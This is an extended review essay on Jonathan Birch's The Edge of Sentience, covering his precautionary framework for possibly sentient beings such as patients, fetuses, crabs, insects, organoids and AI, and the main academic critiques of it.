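# Reviews and critiques of Jonathan Birch's The Edge of Sentience

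## What the book proposes and how it was received

*The Edge of Sentience* (2024), by Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, is about how to treat beings that might be able to feel. Its cases include people with severe brain injuries, human fetuses, brain tissue grown in laboratories, fish, crabs, insects and AI systems. Scientists disagree about what a being needs to feel, and Birch does not expect them to settle the matter soon. Doctors, farmers, regulators and engineers have to act in the meantime, so he offers them a framework for choosing precautions, along with 26 proposals about particular cases.

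Birch opens the book with Kate Bainbridge, who at 26 developed inflammation of the brain and spinal cord. For around five months she had cycles of sleep and waking but responded to nobody, and her doctors presumed she was unconscious. They gave her a tracheostomy (an opening in the windpipe) and a feeding tube without explaining either to her. Eric Schwitzgebel and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong (2026), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, a review essay for *Ethics*, add that she was not sedated. When Bainbridge could communicate again, by keyboard, she reported that she had been conscious, frightened and in pain. She wrote of the feeding tube, "I wondered why I did not eat," and said she had tried holding her breath to escape the pain.

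Birch concludes from such cases that the risks are asymmetric. People who treat a sentient being as if it felt nothing tend to do it terrible harm, even when they intend none, while the opposite mistake may waste money and attention, which he thinks is often less serious and easier to control. So he wants to err on the side of caution, but he recognizes that this advice gives little guidance, because almost anything from a token gesture to a ruinous ban could count as cautious. Most of his framework is about how much caution to take.

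### The definitions and the three principles

Birch uses "sentience" to mean the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. A being can be sentient without being able to reflect or reason.

Since nobody can say for certain which beings have this capacity, Birch asks instead whether a system is a *sentience candidate*, which present evidence can answer. A system qualifies if the evidence implies a realistic possibility of sentience that policy-makers would be irresponsible to ignore, and is rich enough for people to identify risks to the system's welfare and to design and assess precautions. Experts need not think sentience likely, but they do need positive evidence, because everything would qualify if it were enough that sentience couldn't be ruled out. To judge which possibilities are realistic, Birch relies on a proposed scientific meta-consensus, an agreement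 among scientists about which rival theories deserve to be taken seriously, though not about which is true.

An *investigation priority* does not qualify as a sentience candidate but should be studied further. More research could plausibly make it a candidate, and human activity already affects it in ways that might call for precautions if it were one.

Whether something is a sentience candidate depends partly on practical considerations, because the definition requires rich evidence. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong give the example of an omnipotent God, who would not be a candidate because we have little idea what could threaten God's welfare.

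Three principles connect these definitions to action. In plain words:

1. Do not cause gratuitous suffering, whether on purpose or through recklessness or negligence. Suffering is gratuitous if the activity that causes it is indefensible, or if the activity is defensible but people take less than proportionate precautions.
2. If your decisions could make a sentience candidate suffer, you must consider which precautions would be proportionate to that risk. To skip the question is reckless or negligent, whatever you privately believe about the creature. Society should also reach a decision, and not leave the matter open indefinitely.
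3. Informed, inclusive and democratic processes should determine what is proportionate, and people should revisit the decision periodically and when important new evidence appears.

Birch deliberately keeps the principles minimal so that Kantians, utilitarians, religious believers and animal rights theorists can all accept them, each for their own reasons. As a result, the principles alone are not enough to decide whether to close a farm or ban a cooking method. They even allow for doing nothing. If dust mites turned out to be sentience candidates, he says, we might still find no proportionate way to help them.

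Birch therefore proposes a two-stage procedure for making practical decisions. Experts first judge whether a being is a sentience candidate. A citizens' panel, a group of ordinary people who hear from the experts, then judges which precautions are proportionate. Birch separates the two jobs because he fears a "tyranny of expert values", in which advisers' own moral priorities determine policy without democratic scrutiny.

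### A case run through the procedure: boiling crabs alive

Cooks commonly kill crabs and lobsters by dropping them into boiling water. Birch proposes a ban on doing this without stunning the animal first. He does not stage a panel on the question, but he gives readers enough material to work through it.

The experts' stage has largely happened. The UK's environment department, Defra, commissioned a team led by Birch to review the evidence of sentience in cephalopod molluscs (octopuses, squid and their relatives) and decapod crustaceans (crabs, lobsters, shrimps and their relatives). The team reviewed over 300 studies and reported in 2021. It used eight criteria. *Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework*, by Fischer, Gottlieb and colleagues, divides them into four about the nervous system and four about behaviour. For each group of animals, the team stated how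 confident it was that the group met each criterion.

Some of the evidence concerned whether animals weigh harms against benefits. Hermit crabs trade off the voltage of an electric shock against the quality of the shell they would lose by fleeing. In other experiments, researchers at the University of Bordeaux let crayfish explore a maze with light and dark arms. Crayfish stressed with electric fields became much less willing to enter the light arms, and a human anti-anxiety drug restored their willingness. These findings and the rest of the evidence are enough for Birch to count most of the familiar crabs and lobsters as sentience candidates, though neither finding proves that a crustacean feels anything.

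Experts would also describe the risk to the panel. In recordings that Birch cites, Fregin and Bickmeyer found intense nervous activity that began when the animal entered boiling water and lasted well over a minute, sometimes two and a half minutes.

Policy-makers would then publish a shortlist of feasible options, and outside groups could force them to add others. The list might, for example, have three options: leave the practice alone, require stunning, or ban the sale of crabs and lobsters for food. The panel would apply the four PARC tests to each option.

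The first test is permissibility-in-principle, which an option passes if it could ever form part of an acceptable response, given the values people share. Measures that violate absolute human rights, such as the right not to be tortured, fail this test. All three options probably pass.

To pass the test of adequacy, an option must reduce the risk to an acceptable level or, if no option can, reduce it as much as any permissible option would. Doing nothing seems to fail this test, but stunning is harder to judge. Fregin and Bickmeyer found that a leading electrical stunner left lobsters and crayfish unresponsive for between ten and sixty minutes. Stunned crayfish still showed a nervous response when put in boiling water, but a much weaker one. Nobody knows whether a stunned animal is unconscious or what the induced seizure feels like. The experts' job is to report this uncertainty, and the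 citizens decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

If they accept the remaining risk, stunning is adequate, and a ban on sales fails the test of reasonable necessity because it imposes more burdens than adequacy requires. If they do not accept it, the definition of adequacy gives them reason to favour the ban.

Last, the panel tests for consistency by comparing the option with how society handles similar risks, and it must be able to justify any difference. Birch thinks boiling a bird alive would be very obviously wrong, so a panel that tolerated boiling crabs alive would need evidence for the distinction, not just habit. A ban on sales would also be hard to justify in a country that lets people farm mammals and birds under welfare rules. Birch himself prefers compulsory stunning, but he offers it as a proposal for a panel to debate and says no government should adopt his proposals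 without such discussion.

### Which beings fall where

| Status | Beings |
| --- | --- |
| Sentience candidates | Human fetuses from the start of the second trimester; all adult vertebrates; octopuses, squid and cuttlefish; crabs, lobsters, crayfish and caridean shrimps; adult insects |
| Candidates if they meet a condition | Neural organoids (laboratory-grown models of brain tissue) with a working brainstem, or an artificial equivalent, that regulates arousal and produces sleep-wake cycles; AI systems that show signs of having recreated features which leading computational theories link to consciousness |
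| Investigation priorities | Penaeid shrimps and the rest of their suborder; insect larvae; spiders; snails and other gastropods; nematode worms |
| Neither | Brain-dead people; zygotes; disconnected spinal cords; tissue samples; single-celled organisms; plants |

Birch proposes that clinicians treat every patient in Bainbridge's condition as possibly able to feel, and that they give pain relief whenever they see signs that would indicate pain in a conscious patient.

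Whether Birch classes an animal as a sentience candidate or an investigation priority depends partly on how much scientists have studied it. Penaeid shrimps are investigation priorities because researchers have barely studied sentience in their suborder, even though they include the whiteleg shrimp, the most commercially important farmed shrimp in the world. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that some investigation priorities might be just as sentient as the candidates. Birch ranks insect larvae below adults because their central complex, a brain region on which he rests much of his case for insects, is not fully developed. He calls this a judgement call on which other expert panels could easily differ.

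The law does not follow the table exactly. The evidence on penaeid shrimps was thin, but the 2021 team recommended protecting all decapods because a statute based on an obscure suborder would have confused the officials applying it. The government agreed. The Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 requires ministers to consider how their decisions affect animal welfare, and it covers all cephalopods and decapods. It leaves out insects, which Defra had excluded from the review from the start.

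### Reception

General reviewers liked the book. In *Can AI feel distress?*, a review for *Nature*, the bioethicist Jonathan Kimmelman called it "a masterclass in public-facing philosophy". He opened by warning that ignoring questions about sentience may permit a slow catastrophe, while answering yes too hastily would needlessly restrict people's freedoms. Gregory Tague (2024), in the journal *Leonardo*, found the book readable, richly detailed and controversial, but complained of a long stretch of jargon in the discussion of consciousness. Mustafa Demir (2026), in *Listening beyond the human*, a review for the human-animal studies journal *TRACE*, praised the balance of science and philosophy. He doubted the emphasis on adult animals, since larvae become adults, and worried that citizens' assemblies would default to human interests. The philosopher Kristin Andrews (2025), who had earlier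 written with Birch about sentience in animals and AI, reviewed the book for *Philosophy of Science* that August.

Several academic critics single out Birch's effect on British law. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong call it impressive, and the legal scholar John Adenitire (2026), in *Animal ethics and the lowest common denominator*, praises it along with the book's clarity and scientific rigour. The interviewer in LSE's *Expert voices Jonathan Birch*, on his university's website, credits the 2021 report with helping to shape the Act. The timing supports them, since Defra tabled the amendment that added cephalopods and decapods on the day it published the report. But animal welfare groups had already criticised the first draft for covering only vertebrates, so Birch's team was not the only influence. The episode also tests only half the scheme, because experts assessed the evidence much as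 the book recommends, but ministers and Parliament decided what to do about it instead of a citizens' panel.

The largest body of commentary is a symposium in the journal *Animal Sentience*. It begins with Birch's (2025) summary of the book, *Précis of The Edge of Sentience*, which was followed by 21 commentaries in 2026. The contributors include philosophers such as David DeGrazia and Tim Crane, the neuroscientist Christof Koch and the bee researcher Martin Giurfa. Five of the 21 titles refer to artificial systems, and others refer to fetuses, pigs and insects. Mark Briffa and Lynne Sneddon (2026), in *On the edge of science?*, see unresolved problems in defining sentience but find the case for further research compelling.

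Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong argue that the principles, taken at face value, could require drastically demoting human interests in favour of insects or AI, and that Birch avoids this only by leaving the decisions to human panels. One of them is tempted to accept the demotion, while the other would rather give up or qualify any principle that leads to it. Adenitire has the opposite worry, that a framework seeking agreement among deeply opposed moral outlooks may give animals only the minimum protection everyone can accept, and that Birch lowers this minimum further by including academic positions that deny animals moral status.

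Other critics question whether the framework is as neutral as it looks. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong say that a consensus built around suffering risks sidelining people who care more about autonomy, tradition or religious command. *Sentience and society*, a commentary in *Mind & Language*, is sympathetic to the approach but argues that the experts' half of the procedure does not sufficiently account for the moral and social values that already shape scientific work. Tomasz Żuradzki (2026), in *The varieties of precaution*, calls the book ambitious and timely, but asks for a better justification for prioritizing the avoidance of missed sentience, one that considers differences between domains.

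Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong also doubt, on practical grounds, that lay panels could master such technical disputes, or that a country could convene a new panel for every policy and every sentience candidate and recall it whenever the evidence changed.

Birch had not responded in the symposium's thread by 1 December 2026, and no published reply to the book's other critics has been found. His June 2026 reply, *How to Live Nonviolently in a Large Sentient World*, answers three commentaries on a different article of his, about a Gandhian approach to animal ethics. In it he defends the view that robust rights for individual insects are untenable, which bears on the charge that his position asks too much of humans. Otherwise, his answers to the critics are those he had already given in the book.

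## Which views and which beings count: the zone of reasonable disagreement

Before experts can list sentience candidates, somebody has to decide which views about sentience to consider. Birch calls the range of scientific and ethical views that policy must take seriously the zone of reasonable disagreement, and he explains its limits with three imaginary people. A campaigner insists that people anaesthetize the bacteria on their hands with orange juice before using antibacterial soap. A follower of Descartes maintains that the pineal gland is the seat of consciousness and refuses to read any later work. A sadist wants humanity to maximize the suffering of animals. Although nobody has a complete theory of sentience that could refute the campaigner, Birch thinks we may dismiss all three, because the campaigner has no evidence, the Cartesian ignores the evidence and the sadist's values are abhorrent.

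### Five positions on what a brain needs

For practical decisions, Birch proposes a shorter list of five positions on what a nervous system needs for sentience. His scientific meta-consensus covers these five.

| Birch's label | What sentience requires | Animals that could have it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R1 | Mechanisms distinctive to primates, for example in the granular prefrontal cortex at the front of the brain | Primates |
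| R2 | Mechanisms distinctive to the mammalian neocortex, the brain's layered outer sheet | Mammals |
| R3 | The neocortex, or another structure that does a similar job, such as the pallium of birds | Mammals, birds and perhaps others |
| R4 | Integrative mechanisms below the cortex, centred on the midbrain | Vertebrates |
| R5 | Those midbrain mechanisms, or another structure that does a similar job, such as the central complex of insects | Vertebrates and some invertebrates |

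All five views have defenders. Edmund Rolls, who ties consciousness to a sophisticated kind of thought, is at the restrictive end, and several leading computational theories fit R3. Bjorn Merker and Jaak Panksepp treat the midbrain as central to consciousness, and Andrew Barron and Colin Klein made a similar case for insects.

Birch's list of reasonable views is long, but it excludes several. He rejects any view on which sentience needs language, because people who lose their language after a brain injury and later recover it can often describe what they experienced in the meantime. He rejects the cerebellum as a basis for sentience, although it has about 69 billion neurons to the cortex's 16 billion, because people born without one have trouble controlling their movements but can otherwise develop normally. He also doesn't think a spinal cord is enough. People already act on a consensus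 about this, since doctors take organs from brain-dead donors whose spinal cords may still work, and courts do not entertain the objection that the donor might feel the surgery.

A being's sentience counts as a realistic possibility if even one of the five positions credibly allows for it, so the more inclusive positions decide many of the disputed cases. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong ask why Birch calls the idea of conscious plants speculative but not the midbrain theories. Birch thinks Merker and Panksepp gave strong, though inconclusive, reasons to take the midbrain theories seriously. But he offers no general rule for when reasons are strong enough, and says the cases differ too much for one.

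The two reviewers also complain that Birch announces a consensus and then discusses reputable theorists who deny it. This objection seems weaker, since a scientist can believe that insects feel nothing and still agree that insect sentience is a realistic possibility. But Birch argues only that everyone should be able to agree on this, which doesn't show that scientists do.

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong suggest that a species might count as a sentience candidate if more than 20 per cent of academics in the relevant fields gave its sentience a probability of more than 20 per cent. This is a low bar, because a species could pass with an average probability of just over 4 per cent if everyone else put it at zero. The test would at least make the meta-consensus measurable, but somebody would have to choose the relevant fields, and deciding whether to poll the biologists who believe in plant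 sentience would reopen the dispute over which views count. Daniel West's (2026) commentary in the symposium, *Navigating the edge of sentience without a scientific meta-consensus*, also addresses this part of the framework.

### Lakhany's dilemma

Farhan Lakhany (2026), a philosopher at San José State University, argues in *Walking the Tightrope* that Birch cannot have both of the things he wants. The argument turns on biopsychism, the view that all living things are conscious, plants and bacteria included. It runs as follows:

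1. Birch promises to guide action without taking sides on the metaphysics of consciousness.
2. He admits biopsychism to the zone of reasonable disagreement.
3. His working criteria nevertheless exclude plants and single-celled organisms, because they demand evidence that biopsychists consider irrelevant.
4. If he keeps to the broad standard of the zone, he stays neutral, but all life becomes a candidate and the framework guides nothing.
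5. If he insists on scientific evidence, the framework does guide action, but insisting on it is the sort of theoretical commitment he meant to avoid.

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong would reject the second step. They say that Birch calls biopsychism merely speculative and so puts it outside the zone. Birch's text supports Lakhany. On the page they cite, Birch calls biopsychism a reasonable but highly speculative hypothesis, and his map of the zone in chapter 6 includes it as "Biopsychism-as-hypothesis". He leaves it out only from the five positions. Birch is happy for people to discuss it in seminars but does not think anyone should base precautions on it at present. He takes the same view of the full version of integrated information theory, which Christof Koch, another contributor to the symposium, has helped to develop.

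Birch's own wording contributes to the confusion. In chapter 3 he describes the views in the zone as reasonable bases for action, and says that people should set aside speculation that has no evidence behind it. By that description, biopsychism should fall outside the zone. In effect, he draws a wide boundary around the views a reasonable person may hold and a narrow one around the views that may justify a policy, but he describes the wide boundary in terms that suit the narrow one.

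The fourth step is much weaker once we separate the two boundaries, because for Birch a view's place in the zone never settles which beings are candidates. To be a candidate, a being must also be understood well enough for us to identify risks to its welfare, and it is hard to say what would hurt a bacterium. A biopsychist might answer that cells move towards some chemicals and away from others. Birch replies that a cell can respond to a stimulus without feeling it.

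The fifth step is harder to escape. Birch says that biopsychists can also join the meta-consensus if they admit that their view is speculative and wait for better evidence, but some of them will not admit this. Arthur Reber's *What if all animals are sentient?* had answered an earlier version of Birch's precautionary principle using a theory that traces consciousness to the cell. Reber and two colleagues later claimed that bacteria fit Birch's criteria for pain well if the references to nervous systems are deleted. Birch checked the evidence and found that, for avoidance learning in single-celled organisms, Reber and a co-author had relied on anecdotal observations of one species from the early 1900s. For decision-making, they had cited a magazine article whose author playfully credited the bacterium *E. coli* with free will.

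This damages Reber's case but does not answer Lakhany, whose point is about what could count as evidence. Birch challenges believers in plant sentience to find in plants either behaviour like that of an injured octopus, which tends its wound and avoids the chamber where it was hurt, or a structure comparable to the insect central complex. Scientists take these signs seriously because of what they know about mammals. If plants feel in some way that needs no nervous system, both tests might miss it.

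So Birch is neutral among the five positions, and largely neutral on the mind-body problem, since a dualist or a panpsychist could accept most of them. But on policy he is not neutral between biopsychism and its rivals. This is less neutrality than Lakhany takes him to promise, but it is hard to see how a government could work with more, because without some requirement of evidence it would have no answer to the soap campaigner. Birch also concedes that calling something a sentience candidate involves a value judgement about which possibilities it would be irresponsible to ignore.

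### Hermit crabs, insects and larvae

Even with agreement on the five positions, experts would still have to decide what an animal's behaviour shows. Briffa and Sneddon, who work on aquatic animals, discuss this problem of turning the concept of sentience into something scientists can measure.

Hermit crabs trade off electric shocks against the quality of their shells. Birch infers that a crab must somehow represent how good its shell is, and not just sense it, to weigh what it would lose by leaving. He contrasts the crabs with the nematode worm *C. elegans*, which has fewer than 400 neurons. The worm will cross a surface that dries it out to reach an attractive smell, but only if it is hungry enough. This resembles the crab's choice, but Birch gives it little weight because hunger probably just reduces the worm's detection of threats, through a single connection between two neurons.

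Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong reply that the crab might represent nothing, or might weigh its options without feeling anything. A chess program weighs the loss of a bishop against control of the board, and people make complex adjustments to stay upright without being conscious of most of them. These examples show that weighing alone is poor evidence of feeling, but the reviewers overstate how much Birch relies on it. They quote him as saying that evaluative representation is the marker that raises the probability of sentience, but omit the start of his sentence, which limits the remark to trade-offs. For insects, he combines four kinds of evidence: traditional signs of pain, tests of whether bad experiences make an animal's judgements more pessimistic, brain anatomy, and tests of memory and learning.

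The learning tests are Birch's best reply to the objection, because he looks for kinds of learning that conscious perception seems to help in humans. Lina Skora and colleagues found tentative evidence that people need to be aware of the cues to learn even simple tasks through reward and punishment, which might suggest that a sea slug that learns this way is conscious too. But Björn Brembs (who also wrote a commentary for the symposium) and colleagues produced the simplest form of this learning in single neurons removed from sea slugs. Birch concludes that the simplest form is no evidence of sentience and that researchers should test snails and slugs on harder tasks. Critics can still ask whether an animal could do each harder task unconsciously.

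Birch thinks the evidence is already good enough to count bees and fruit flies as sentience candidates. Extending candidature to all adult insects is a much larger step, since scientists know of about a million insect species and only around 45,000 vertebrates. He argues from consistency. He accepts all fish because they share midbrain mechanisms that studies of a few species have linked to sentience, and all adult insects share a central complex, which evolution has preserved remarkably well. In an earlier commentary, he gave pragmatic grounds for protecting a whole order of animals on evidence from one species. Insects are a class made up of many orders, so under that rule alone the evidence from bees and flies would cover only their two orders. For other insects, such as beetles and crickets, he depends mostly on the anatomy.

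Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong also question the anatomical argument. They say that on the more popular theories, consciousness depends on connections among neural elements, not on the presence of a particular region. Birch can partly accommodate this, because the central complex matters to him for its function, which is to integrate information much as the vertebrate midbrain does. The objection is stronger against his ranking of larvae as only investigation priorities, because if consciousness depends on connections, an unfinished central complex does not show that the necessary ones are missing.

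This matters a good deal because many insect farms raise larvae, such as those of the black soldier fly, and kill them before they become adults. Birch makes the classification matter less by proposing that farms should need a licence for investigation priorities as well as for candidates. He also concedes that another panel might reasonably demote sharks, rays, lampreys, hagfish and all insects except bees and fruit flies.

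### Whose values count

The ethical half of the zone is at least as wide. Birch includes utilitarians, Kantians, the major religions and people who value all living things or whole ecosystems. He even includes views on which animals have no moral standing of their own. Kant thought that a man who tortures a dog does the dog no wrong and violates only a duty to himself, by eroding the sympathy he needs in dealing with people. The philosopher Peter Carruthers argued in 1992 that concern for animal welfare distracts people from human need and that we should want to roll it back. Birch admits he is tempted to exclude such views, but he keeps them because their defenders argue in good faith and respond to reasons.

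Adenitire thinks this sort of inclusion lowers the standard of protection, and Birch's definitions show how it could. Birch calls an activity indefensible only if it couldn't be defended on any view in the zone. If even one view provides a strong reason for the activity, people may continue it as long as they take proportionate precautions. Each permissive view that Birch admits can therefore shorten, but never lengthen, the list of practices he would stop outright.

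Birch accepts modest principles to get consensus, but he words the duty to avoid gratuitous suffering as a minimum, so panels can demand more. Adenitire would prefer to start from rights, which he thinks would protect animals more robustly. He concedes that governments are less likely to adopt them, which matters a great deal if the aim is to change the law.

It is also unclear which beings would have rights. Angie Pepper (2026), in *In Defence of Robust Rights for All Sentient Creatures*, criticizes Birch's separate proposal that people may harm insects when health or agriculture requires it. If all adult insects had such rights, farmers would presumably have to rethink pest control as well as slaughter.

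Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong are more concerned that the consensus favours avoiding suffering over other values. They propose widening the first principle, so that people must also avoid gratuitously violating the principles of any ethical view in the zone. This would be more even-handed, but reasonable ethical views conflict with one another far more often than they conflict with a ban on pointless suffering. Taking an antibiotic, for example, goes against the principles of someone who values all life. Nearly every dispute would then depend on what counts as a gratuitous violation.

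They are right that Birch leans towards sentience, even in deciding who is reasonable. He contends that people who value non-sentient life fall within the zone of reasonable disagreement only if they treat sentience as a major dividing line. He thinks the smallest interest of one sentient being can outweigh the gravest interests of any number of non-sentient microbes, and that a vet treating an infected dog shouldn't need to ask how many bacteria will die. Most people would agree about the dog, but the general claim is much more contestable.

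In *From the edge to the grounds of "sentientism"*, David DeGrazia (2026) notes that Birch endorses the fundamental moral importance of sentience while trying to stay neutral among reasonable moral views. DeGrazia supports the project, but in his own recent book he argues openly for sentientism, the view that sentience is what gives a being moral standing. Birch's personal view is close to this, but he thinks a conscious being with no pleasant or unpleasant feelings, like an extreme version of the Vulcans in *Star Trek*, could still have interests that matter if it could reflect on its goals and endorse them.

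DeGrazia's approach lets readers see the premise and dispute it. But people who reject sentientism would have less reason to accept a policy based on it, and Birch wants their agreement.

### Fetuses

Birch's chapter on fetuses, which Claudia Passos-Ferreira discusses in her commentary *Birch on fetal sentience* (2026), raises both the scientific and the ethical difficulties. Birch presents much of the science through one researcher, Stuart Derbyshire, who in the 1990s called fetal pain a misnomer and argued that conscious experience begins some months after birth. In 2010 Derbyshire belonged to a working group of the UK's Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists, which concluded that a fetus cannot feel pain before 24 weeks because the necessary connections to the cortex do not yet exist. Birch objects that the group's report started from the premise that most pain neuroscientists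 consider the cortex necessary for pain and inferred that earlier pain is not possible.

Derbyshire had changed his mind by 2020, when he and John Bockmann, who disagrees with him about abortion, argued that pain may not need the cortex. Even if it does, they said, working connections reach the subplate, a forerunner of the cortex, from about 12 weeks. Some of their evidence about the subplate was indirect, from a study of hearing in ferrets. Other findings point to later dates. Fetuses respond defensively to a needle from about 18 weeks, and the superior colliculus, a part of the midbrain that is important in Merker's theory, is nearly complete only by 20 weeks.

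Birch chooses the start of the second trimester because it is the earliest credible estimate he has found of when sentience begins. He argues that people should start discussing precautions from that point, but does not claim that the estimate is correct. In 2022 the Royal College still judged pain before 28 weeks unlikely and saw no basis for giving a fetus pain relief during an abortion in the first or second trimester.

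Birch's rule for fetuses is hard to reconcile with his treatment of insect larvae. He counts a 12-week fetus as a sentience candidate even though its midbrain is unfinished, but leaves larvae out because their central complex is unfinished. The cases differ in that researchers have published an estimate of when sentience begins in fetuses, and nobody doubts that adult humans are sentient. But if Birch applied the earliest credible estimate everywhere, somebody would need to look for one for larvae too.

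He separates this from the question of whether abortion is permissible, which he thinks depends mainly on personhood and bodily autonomy. Mary Ann Warren treated sentience as only one part of personhood, alongside reasoning, self-motivated activity, communication and self-awareness. Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined that you wake up connected to a stranger who needs the use of your body for nine months to survive. She argued that you may disconnect yourself, even though the stranger is clearly a sentient person.

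The separation also makes sense within Birch's framework, because his principles are about suffering and the obvious precaution against suffering is pain relief. In high-income countries, about 90 per cent of abortions take place before 12 weeks, when the fetus is not yet a sentience candidate. For later abortions, Birch wants clinicians to be honest about the uncertainty and says that fetal pain relief may sometimes be appropriate. He is unsure who should set the norms, but suggests an assembly with half its members chosen at random from women and half from the whole population.

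Birch discusses the sanctity of life in connection with embryo research, which the UK has long limited to the first 14 days. An embryo at that stage has no brainstem, so if only sentience mattered, governments could extend the limit well beyond what researchers can currently use. Birch declines to recommend this. He says the belief that all human life is sacred, sentient or not, falls within the zone of reasonable disagreement, and that people who hold it should get a fair hearing.

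Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong welcome this acknowledgement but call it an exception. The acknowledgement is uneven even within the chapter. In his proposal on abortion, Birch names personhood and bodily autonomy as the primary questions, and someone who holds all human life sacred would not accept that as a neutral starting point.

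## How much precaution, and who decides

Once experts class an animal as a sentience candidate, Birch's second principle obliges people to consider precautions, but it doesn't specify how burdensome a precaution may be. That depends partly on what "caution" means, which Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong think Birch leaves unclear.

### Caution and expected value

Suppose you can pay 1 unit to remove a 1 per cent chance of losing 1,000. Paying sounds cautious, but it also makes sense on expected value, because the expected loss (the probability multiplied by the size of the loss) is 10. If you instead pay 10 to remove a 1 per cent chance of losing 500, the expected loss is only 5, so you pay more than you save on average. The two reviewers think caution is a distinct principle only if it sometimes recommends payments like the second, which expected-value reasoning would reject.

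Even a small chance that Bainbridge was conscious, multiplied by how much she would have suffered, outweighs the downsides of sedating her, so her case doesn't show that Birch needs such a principle. Yew-Kwang Ng (2017), an economist who commented on an earlier version of Birch's precautionary principle, sees no conflict between precaution and maximizing expected welfare. He argues that if a measure burdens us little or not at all, we should adopt it even for species that have only a small chance of being sentient.

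Birch can't accept this justification, because it rests on welfarism, the view that only welfare ultimately matters, which many reasonable people reject. He makes a similar complaint about some of his LSE colleagues, who want governments to compare policies in WELLBYs, or years of life adjusted for well-being. He objects that the measure builds in a utilitarian value judgement, and that nobody knows whether a dog's WELLBY is worth the same as a human's or seven times as much. Experts don't agree on the probabilities either. Birch told the 80,000 Hours podcast that we need frameworks for managing uncertainty "rather than pretending that we're able to resolve it." Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong reply that rough ranges are often good enough, which is true for Bainbridge but much less so for a beetle.

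Most of Birch's argument requires only that weak evidence be enough to start a discussion about precautions, and a discussion takes fairly few resources. He contrasts this approach with radical precautionary principles, which ban an activity at the first sign of risk.

Birch's PARC tests do allow strict caution, though. If a panel finds a 1 per cent chance of losing 500 unacceptable, it may accept a certain loss of 10 to remove that risk, even though the expected loss is only 5. The test of reasonable necessity excludes only losses beyond what is needed to make the risk acceptable, and doesn't compare them with the expected loss. Another panel with the same evidence could decide to live with the risk. Żuradzki asks Birch to distinguish more clearly between competing forms of risk aversion, which seems fair, since they lead to different policies. *The Philosophical Quarterly* is also due to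 publish a paper on the subject, Carranza Pinedo's *How precaution should track uncertainty in animal sentience judgements* (2026).

### Which mistake is worse

Birch bases his framework on the asymmetry of risk, the claim that wrongly attributing sentience "often" does less serious harm than missing it. He does not derive the framework from a general rule about precaution, and he says somebody could reject precautionary principles for climate change and public health and still accept his.

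Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that "often" is too weak, because missing sentience could often be the worse mistake even if false alarms were also often the worse one. Birch presumably means that missing sentience is generally worse, but to show this he would need to know how frequent and how severe each mistake is, and that depends on the disputed science. The reviewers imagine a runaway trolley that will destroy either a colony of ten million ants or your neighbour. Even if ants are sentient, it isn't obvious which choice is the cautious one.

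History does support Birch. In the 1970s, American doctors often operated on babies without anaesthetic, and some doubted that babies felt pain. In his précis, he says that overconfidence about the absence of sentience has repeatedly led people to neglect serious risks. But the babies, like Bainbridge, were human, and we now know roughly how much they could suffer. Their cases are little help in judging how bad it would be to make the same mistake about an ant.

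The harm done by unnecessary precautions also varies a great deal. Żuradzki (2021), in *Against the Precautionary Approach to Moral Status*, considered a regulator who must permit or ban research on laboratory substitutes for living human brains, such as organoids. If the regulator permits the research and the substitutes turn out to have high moral status, scientists may significantly harm them. If the regulator bans it and they have no such status, society loses the benefits of the research without protecting anyone. Żuradzki complained that many writers considered only the first error, and asked them to explain why even a very slight chance of it should decide the matter.

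For an unresponsive patient, by contrast, a false alarm means some unnecessary pain relief and perhaps false hope for the family, which Birch thinks doctors can manage through clear communication. The asymmetry is therefore very strong for patients and much less certain for organoids or crop pests. For this reason, Żuradzki asks in a 2026 commentary for a justification tailored more closely to each domain, and for a fuller explanation of how one framework produces different recommendations in different cases. Birch's proposals do differ roughly in line with the asymmetry. He wants pain relief for every unresponsive patient who shows signs of pain, but only narrowly targeted bans on organoid research. However, he doesn't provide a way to derive this difference from his principles, because he leaves the weighing to panels.

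### Caution about liberty

Caution can also apply to restricting people's freedom. John Stuart Mill held that society may use force against a person only to prevent harm to others. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong observe that this principle would protect very little freedom if speculative harms counted, since Catholics could then claim that other people's worship harms them. In effect, Mill put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict liberty, while Birch puts it on whoever wants to do something that might hurt a sentience candidate. The reviewers see no reason why either burden should always take priority.

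Birch asks less of people than this objection suggests, since he requires positive evidence of sentience and then asks them only to consider what would be proportionate. The objection is stronger against his licensing scheme for farms, which would restrict farmers even where the evidence falls short of making an animal a sentience candidate.

Birch also recognizes that caution can support opposite policies. In his example, which the reviewers don't mention, the UK closed its schools during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Sarah Lewis and colleagues argued that the precautionary course was to keep them open because closure risked catastrophic harm to children. Under Birch's test of consistency, the panel should look for a response that is proportionate to both risks and, if there isn't one, decide which risk is more severe. This brings liberty and human welfare into the procedure but doesn't specify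 how much weight they should get.

### Insects against humanity

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong think that weight matters enormously, because there are so many insects. They put the number at about 10^19 and suppose that insects are 10 per cent likely to have one-millionth of a human's sentience. Each insect then counts for one ten-millionth of a person, which makes the ten million ants on the trolley track exactly equal to your neighbour. All the insects together count for:

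10^19 × 0.1 × 0.000001 = 10^12, or a trillion people.

There are about 8 billion humans, so insects would have roughly a hundred times humanity's weight. The reviewers conclude that a panel representing species in proportion to this weight would have about a hundred members speaking for insects for every one speaking for humans.

Such a panel might reach very different conclusions about what is proportionate. The reviewers say that an ordinary panel would never consider razing London to prevent the vast number of animal deaths there each year, and they ask what in Birch's principles explains why not. They imagine a visitor from space who has our science and our range of ethical views but no stake in the result. If we told this visitor to err on the side of overattributing sentience and avoiding harm, it might well not put humans first. The reviewers also invent a philosopher, Birch1, who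 accepts Birch's principles, expects human panels to violate them, and recommends something much more radical. They suspect that Birch1's argument is stronger than Birch's.

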